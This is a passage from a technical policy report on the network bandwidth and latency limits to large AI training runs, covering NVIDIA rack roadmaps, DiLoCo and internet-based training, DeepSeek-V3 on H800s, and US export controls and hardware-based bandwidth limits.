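NVIDIA's standard domain grew from eight GPUs in the H100 generation to 72 with Blackwell, and Rubin keeps the same number. Patel and colleagues list four larger systems that NVIDIA plans: a new rack called Kyber with 144 GPUs, a pair of Kyber racks with 288, a group of eight present-day racks with 576 and a group of eight Kyber racks with 1,152. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* explains that NVIDIA for a time called the 72-GPU Rubin rack "NVL144" because it counted the two dies in each package separately. Kyber's 144 are whole GPUs, so its domain is twice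 the size of the 72-GPU rack's.

It is unclear when Kyber will arrive. According to James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, SemiAnalysis reported in July 2026 that problems with the midplane, the large circuit board that replaces the rack's cables, would delay it to 2028. According to 龙, in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, NVIDIA had also planned to place two present-day racks back to back, but dropped the idea after cloud companies objected to the maintenance burden. The same report expected the 576-GPU system to arrive late or in small numbers. NVIDIA denied the Kyber delay and said its roadmap was unchanged, according to Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*.

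Google already builds far larger domains. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes a pod of 4,096 chips, and pods of Google's 2025 Ironwood generation have up to 9,216. Google can do this because it connects the chips in a torus instead of through central switches. Each chip links to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, and the links at each edge wrap round to the opposite side, so the number of links per chip stays the same however large the pod becomes.

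The drawback of a torus is that messages may have to cross many links. In a torus of 16 × 16 × 16 chips, a message between two random chips crosses 12 links on average and 24 at most. This has little effect on an all-reduce, because chips can pass partial sums to their neighbours, but it slows expert parallelism more. If every chip sends equal amounts to all the rest, each byte crosses 12 links on average, so a chip can send at only a twelfth of its total link speed. In an NVL72 rack, by contrast, NVIDIA's switches let every pair of GPUs communicate at full speed. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model largely ignores such differences in wiring and assumes that the delay of an all-reduce does not grow with the number of chips, so it overestimates how well a large torus performs.

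### The formula applied to a Rubin rack

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's closed-form results only cover GPUs up to the H100. The bounds in the next table are new, calculated by applying their formula to NVIDIA's specifications for a 72-GPU Rubin rack, with the same batch size, depth and duration. The calculation assumes a network bandwidth of 200 GB/s per GPU in each direction, which matches Lockwood's figure of 28.8 TB/s per rack for both directions combined.

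| Input or result | FP16 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute C, multiply-accumulates per second | 1.44 × 10¹⁷ | 6.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Network B, numbers per second, one direction | 7.2 × 10¹² | 1.44 × 10¹³ |
| Memory, numbers per second, one direction | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 7.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Minimum width d' | 26,700 | 58,300 |
| Minimum slice b', tokens | 411 | 900 |
| Largest efficient run on bandwidth alone, FLOP | 5 × 10³¹ | 9 × 10³⁰ |

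Both results are roughly 10³¹ FLOP, above the 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP at which delays begin to leave the chips idle, so latency would limit training on a cluster of these racks before bandwidth did. The estimate may be too low, because it assumes that each node keeps its weights in main memory. In FP16, the weights would fit in the much faster on-chip memory if each GPU had about 80 MB of it, and the H100 already has more.

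The limit is about 2,600 times higher than for the H100. Having nine times as many GPUs in the domain contributes a factor of 81, and nearly six times the memory bandwidth per GPU contributes most of the rest. Faster links are not the main reason for the increase, since each GPU's network bandwidth has only kept pace with its compute in FP16.

Precision can change whether bandwidth or latency limits a training run first. If the chips compute in FP8 but still store and send 16-bit numbers, both d' and b' double and the bandwidth limit falls by a factor of 64, to about 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, well below the latency limit. Real training runs mix formats, so their limits probably lie between this figure and the FP8 result in the table.

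### What measured utilization shows

No training run has come near these limits, but published MFU figures allow a partial test of the model. At the scale of past runs, the model predicts that utilization will hardly fall as the cluster grows, provided the developer splits the work well.

Llama 3 fits that prediction. Dubey and colleagues reported an MFU of 43 per cent on 8,192 H100s and 41 per cent on 16,384. They attribute the drop to keeping the total batch the same, which halved each model copy's share. A smaller share leaves less work to fill the pipeline, so the loss reflects the limit on batch size more than link speed. Neither MFU measured during normal running nor Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model accounts for stoppages, such as those caused by hardware failures. Llama 3's training stopped 466 times in 54 days, but the cluster spent over 90 per cent of its time on useful training.

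Software accounts for much of the difference between runs. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reached 55 per cent of peak computing speed on 12,288 GPUs, 1.34 times what a standard training program achieved on the same number. It ran more of the communication at the same time as the arithmetic, but it also changed the model's design and sped up individual operations, so better communication explains only part of the gain.

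*Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) reports a less favourable result. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,048 H100s instead of 128 reduced the speed per GPU by more than a third, mainly because of communication. Utilization was also lower on H100s than on A100s, as one would expect when compute grows faster than bandwidth. But the larger cluster was too large for this model, since 2,048 H100s could give it its 20 tokens per parameter in about two hours. A three-month run would use the same cluster for a far larger model.

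*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports an MFU of about 39 per cent on 2,048 GPUs, by the stricter of two counts. Pipeline idling took up about 2 of the 20 seconds in each training step. Limited memory can also lower MFU, when chips have to discard activations and compute them again in the backward pass. An MFU of 40 per cent therefore does not mean that chips spend the other 60 per cent of their time waiting for the network.

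NVIDIA has published only a projection for training on Rubin. It expects that training a sparse model with 10 trillion parameters will take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as GB200 GPUs. Since Rubin's FP4 compute is 3.5 times the GB200's, NVIDIA is assuming that utilization will not fall. Measurements from large Rubin clusters would test this assumption much better.

### How close current runs are

Leading developers now rarely publish how much compute they use. Epoch AI put the largest known run in 2024 at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and later estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If training compute has kept growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest run in late 2026 is somewhere between 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is 4 to 20 times below the limit for H100 nodes and thousands of times below the latency wall.

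Electricity would limit training runs long before latency did. By NVIDIA's figures, a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 Rubin GPUs. At 40 per cent MFU in FP8, it could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the same time would need nearly a gigawatt, within the reach of the largest developers. Latency starts to matter at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which would need about 140 gigawatts. Reaching the latency wall would take about 900 gigawatts, roughly twice the average electricity consumption of the United States. Cost would also become a constraint before latency did. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that even 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 H100 rental prices.

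The limit most likely to matter soon applies to Rubin racks that compute in FP8 but send and store 16-bit numbers. A run at that limit, 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, would need about 6 gigawatts, and at recent growth rates developers would reach that size in two to three years. They could raise the limit by using larger batches or sending fewer bits.

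## How much bandwidth does training need, and can rules restrict it?

The limits worked out so far assume that all the chips combine their gradients at every training step, but developers don't have to train this way. If groups of chips train separately and combine their results only occasionally, the links between the groups can be hundreds of times slower. That makes it harder for a government to hold back large training runs by restricting bandwidth.

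### Training in separate groups

The best-known method of this kind is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind developed. Every group of chips starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data for a set number of steps. Each group then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The groups average these differences, and an "outer" optimizer applies the average to the starting parameters as if it were a gradient. All the groups then continue training from the updated parameters. The outer optimizer uses momentum, so each update carries over part of the previous ones. This works much better than averaging the groups' parameters.

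The averaging is an all-reduce as large as the one in ordinary data parallelism, but it happens far less often. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that eight groups did as well as fully synchronised training while communicating 500 times less.

The original method still needed a fast link for each exchange, because each group had to send changes to the whole model at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that sends a few layers at a time, lets the chips keep training during the transfer, and rounds each number sent to four bits. In the paper's simulation of models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, the chips were busy 95 per cent of the time with links of 1 to 5 Gb/s between groups. Ordinary data parallelism needed 300 Gb/s for the largest model. The simulation ignored the links within each group.

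In both versions, a slow or broken group holds up the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) removes this dependence with a central synchroniser that combines whatever updates have arrived and gives more weight to groups that have processed more tokens. In a simulated cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, eight independent groups did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training that could continue without the failed chips. The groups can also use different generations of chip.

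It is less clear how much extra compute these methods need. The Decoupled DiLoCo team found no real loss in models of up to 9 billion parameters. Its 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 per cent on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training, a gap no larger than the differences between runs of the ordinary method. But benchmarks can miss a modest loss of efficiency. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) fitted scaling laws for DiLoCo. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), its results imply that going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If the penalty kept growing at that rate, 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a single cluster, but no one has tested anywhere near that many.

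### A 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet

As of March 2026, the largest model trained this way was Covenant-72B, according to its developers. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an average of 17 groups at a time, each with at least eight B200 GPUs, trained the model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with the hardware could join, and software scored each group's updates to filter out bad ones.

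The groups exchanged updates every 30 steps. Each group sent only the 64 largest numbers from each block of 4,096, using two bits for each number's value and 12 bits for its position. This made an update for the whole model about 2 GB, 146 times smaller than it would have been in 32-bit numbers. Each group saved what it had not sent and added it to later updates.

Each 20 minutes of training was followed by an exchange of about 70 seconds, so communication took up only 5.5 per cent of the time. Lidin and colleagues put the link speeds at no more than 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads, but downloading 2 GB from each of 19 other groups at 500 Mb/s would take ten minutes. The timing would fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, so the links may have been eight times faster than stated. Even then, a group would have downloaded at only 4 Gb/s, about 800 times slower than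 the combined network ports of an eight-GPU H100 server.

The next table compares the result with two models trained in ordinary data centres and with INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet. Compute is calculated as six FLOP per parameter per token. MMLU consists of exam questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a text.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute, FLOP | MMLU, % | HellaSwag, % |
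|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B is roughly as good as the two data-centre models, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The models were trained on different data, and the last part of Covenant-72B's training used a selected mixture that included instructions and mathematics, which may have raised its MMLU score. The data-centre models are also old (LLaMA-2 dates from 2023), and the largest runs of late 2026 probably use 2,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B did.

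### What each group still needs

DiLoCo reduces only the traffic between copies of the model. Within the group of chips that holds each copy, tensor and expert parallelism still move activations between chips at every layer, so those chips need fast links.

Each group also needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, counts 16 bytes per parameter for a common training set-up, which covers the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's records. A model with 535 billion parameters then needs about 8.6 terabytes, or the memory of at least 44 B200s, not counting activations. Eight B200s can hold about 99 billion parameters, so Covenant-72B was fairly close to the limit for its smallest groups. DiLoCo also stores the shared starting parameters and the outer optimizer's momentum, which raises the memory for the model and optimizer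 by two-thirds. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of this extra data in the host computer's ordinary memory, leaving about 2 per cent extra on the accelerators for a 100-billion-parameter model.

Developers could give each group only some of the layers, so that no group needs a full copy of the model. Epoch AI reports that the company Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, compressing the activations passed between groups by up to 100 times. It is unclear whether such strong compression would work for a frontier model.

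### Training across distant data centres

Companies that can lay their own fibre may not need DiLoCo. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through a hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP using 10 gigawatts, spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites combine their gradients at every step over 4,800 kilometres of fibre. For a model with 72 trillion parameters, neighbouring sites would need links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

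Each exchange would take about 0.22 seconds and each step nearly five seconds, so the distance would barely slow the run. The step time assumes a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, which Epoch AI extrapolated from smaller runs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use slower growth in batch size as their baseline, which would give about 30 million tokens. Each step would then last only 0.13 seconds, less than the exchange, and the sites would spend most of their time waiting unless they synchronised less often.

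DiLoCo is still subject to the limit on batch size, because every extra group adds tokens to each step. Covenant-72B's groups each processed about 390,000 tokens per step. Ten thousand such groups would process 3.9 billion tokens per step, well above Epoch AI's figure for a far larger run. Each group could process fewer tokens per step, but it would then have less work to do between exchanges.

Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the public internet technically feasible but doubts that its supporters can gather enough chips this decade. The largest internet-based runs have grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but they started 1,000 times smaller. A network as large as Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

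### Export rules based on bandwidth

The US government has already tried to use interconnect bandwidth to decide which chips China may buy. In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted chips that met two thresholds, citing China's use of advanced computing for weapons and surveillance. The first was a score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The second was at least 600 GB/s of bandwidth, counting both directions and all connections except those to memory. The bandwidth threshold excluded gaming cards, which can have plenty of computing power but lack fast links to other chips.

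NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market with the same computing power for AI but with NVLink cut to 400 GB/s. In October 2023, the Bureau dropped the bandwidth test. A chip now needed a licence if its compute score, renamed total processing performance, reached 4,800. A chip scoring at least 1,600 also needed one if its performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was 5.92 or more. A second tier covered some less powerful chips. The government said the density test was meant to prevent workarounds such as combining many small chips to match a restricted one.

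CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that the Bureau put too much weight on interconnect speed as a chokepoint and underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. Suppliers could also get below a bandwidth limit more easily than the Bureau expected.

NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had much less computing power than the H100 but the same NVLink bandwidth. The ratios in the table are again based on FP16 speeds.

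| Chip | Compute score | Dense FP16, TFLOP/s | NVLink, GB/s | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 312 | 600 | 520 |
| A800 | 4,990 | 312 | 400 | 780 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 989 | 900 | 1,100 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 989 | 400 | 2,470 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 148 | 900 | 160 |

The first rule led to the H800, which has more than twice the H100's compute-to-bandwidth ratio, and the second led to the H20, whose ratio is one-fifteenth of the H800's. The H20 is a poor chip for large training runs, but its fast links and memory make it good for inference.

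The government later restricted bandwidth again in other ways. In December 2024, it restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with accelerators, as CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* notes. In April 2025, it told NVIDIA that the H20, and any chip matching its memory or interconnect bandwidth, needed a licence for China because the chips might end up in a supercomputer there. It later began to grant licences. In January 2026, the Bureau agreed to consider sales to China case by case for chips with a compute score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. NVIDIA's H200, with 4,800 GB/s of memory bandwidth, qualifies, but its Blackwell chips do not. The policy sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth.

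The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), it also extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, with an exclusion for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. The Bureau says it wants to stop foreign rivals from using rented chips to train and run advanced models that could support military or intelligence work. The data-centre restriction depends on how much computing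 power a customer gets, regardless of link speed.

### DeepSeek-V3 on H800s

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, whose link bandwidth NVIDIA had reduced to comply with the 2022 rule, so the run shows what a developer could do with slower links. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek's technical report, published in December 2024, gives 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.66 million GPU-hours for the main training run. Those figures imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two months.

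Zhao and colleagues explain that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because NVLink was too slow for it. DeepSeek instead used 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Each token goes to eight of a layer's 256 experts, and DeepSeek restricted those eight to at most four servers. The token's activations cross InfiniBand once to each of those servers, then travel over NVLink to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts.

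Even with this arrangement, communication between servers took about as long as the arithmetic. DeepSeek kept most of it from slowing training by working on two slices of the batch at once, computing with one while sending data for the other. It also sent some activations in FP8. Managing the traffic occupied 20 of each GPU's 132 processing blocks, or about 15 per cent of them.

The V3 run shows that a skilled team could train a strong model on about 2,000 chips even with NVLink cut by more than half. The cut may still have made training slower or harder, but DeepSeek published no matching run on H100s for comparison. It also doesn't show how H800s would perform in a much larger run, because V3 used about a fifteenth as much compute as the largest known run of 2024.

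The H800 is also a weak test of whether bandwidth limits can work, because NVIDIA responded to the 2022 rule by slowing only the links inside each server. Each H800 still had a 400 Gb/s InfiniBand port for the network between servers, the same as an H100. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, that network sets the size of the largest efficient training run.

### Limiting bandwidth in hardware

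Some researchers have proposed restricting the network between servers and leaving the links inside them alone. The RAND paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024) describes a "fixed set" of chips. The manufacturer would build each chip to recognise the other members of a small approved group and exchange data with them at full speed, but only slowly with anything else. Buyers could run models, do research and train small models, but would struggle to join many sets into a cluster for a frontier run. Kulp and colleagues suggest that the government could exempt such chips from export controls, which would give access to customers who now need a licence.

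rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* takes up the idea as one possible requirement for certifying chips as secure. It would leave current controls in place and add new ones only for chips without adequate security. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, look beyond export control to hardware that could help to verify how developers train AI.

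A limit of this kind would greatly restrict ordinary training. The size of the largest efficient run varies with the fourth power of network bandwidth, so making the network between H100 servers ten times slower would cut it from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little less than DeepSeek-V3 used. A developer could do a larger run by letting chips sit idle part of the time, but would have to buy many more of them.

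DiLoCo weakens this argument considerably. Covenant-72B's groups resembled fixed sets of eight GPUs, with fast links inside each group and internet connections between them. To hinder that kind of training, the links out of a set would have to be slower than an ordinary internet connection, which would also interfere with loading data and serving users. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that governments can easily detect a single large data centre but may find it harder to regulate training that developers spread over many places.

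Small sets of chips would still make a frontier training run more expensive and harder to organise, but not impossible. Eight B200s cannot hold a frontier model, a run over thousands of sets may need several times as much compute, and the batch size limits how many sets can usefully take part.

But sets of eight would be too small for many lawful users, because running large models now also takes many connected chips. DeepSeek's technical report describes using 320 GPUs together to generate text with V3, with the experts spread among them. NVIDIA sells its 72-GPU racks partly for this kind of work. If regulators allowed a whole Rubin rack as one set, its memory could hold about 1.3 trillion parameters at 16 bytes each. At 40 per cent MFU in FP8, the rack could perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, slightly more than DeepSeek used to train V3. A set large enough for today's inference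 could therefore train a model close to the frontier of two years ago without communicating with other sets.

Fixed sets would also make chips less useful to buyers with no interest in frontier training. A cloud company could not regroup its chips as demand changed, or easily replace a failed one with a spare from another set. A university that bought two sets in different years could not combine them for a large scientific simulation. Manufacturers would have to add security features that resist tampering for the life of the chip, and some authority would have to approve changes to the sets. Regulators could reduce these problems by allowing larger sets, but larger sets would also allow more training.
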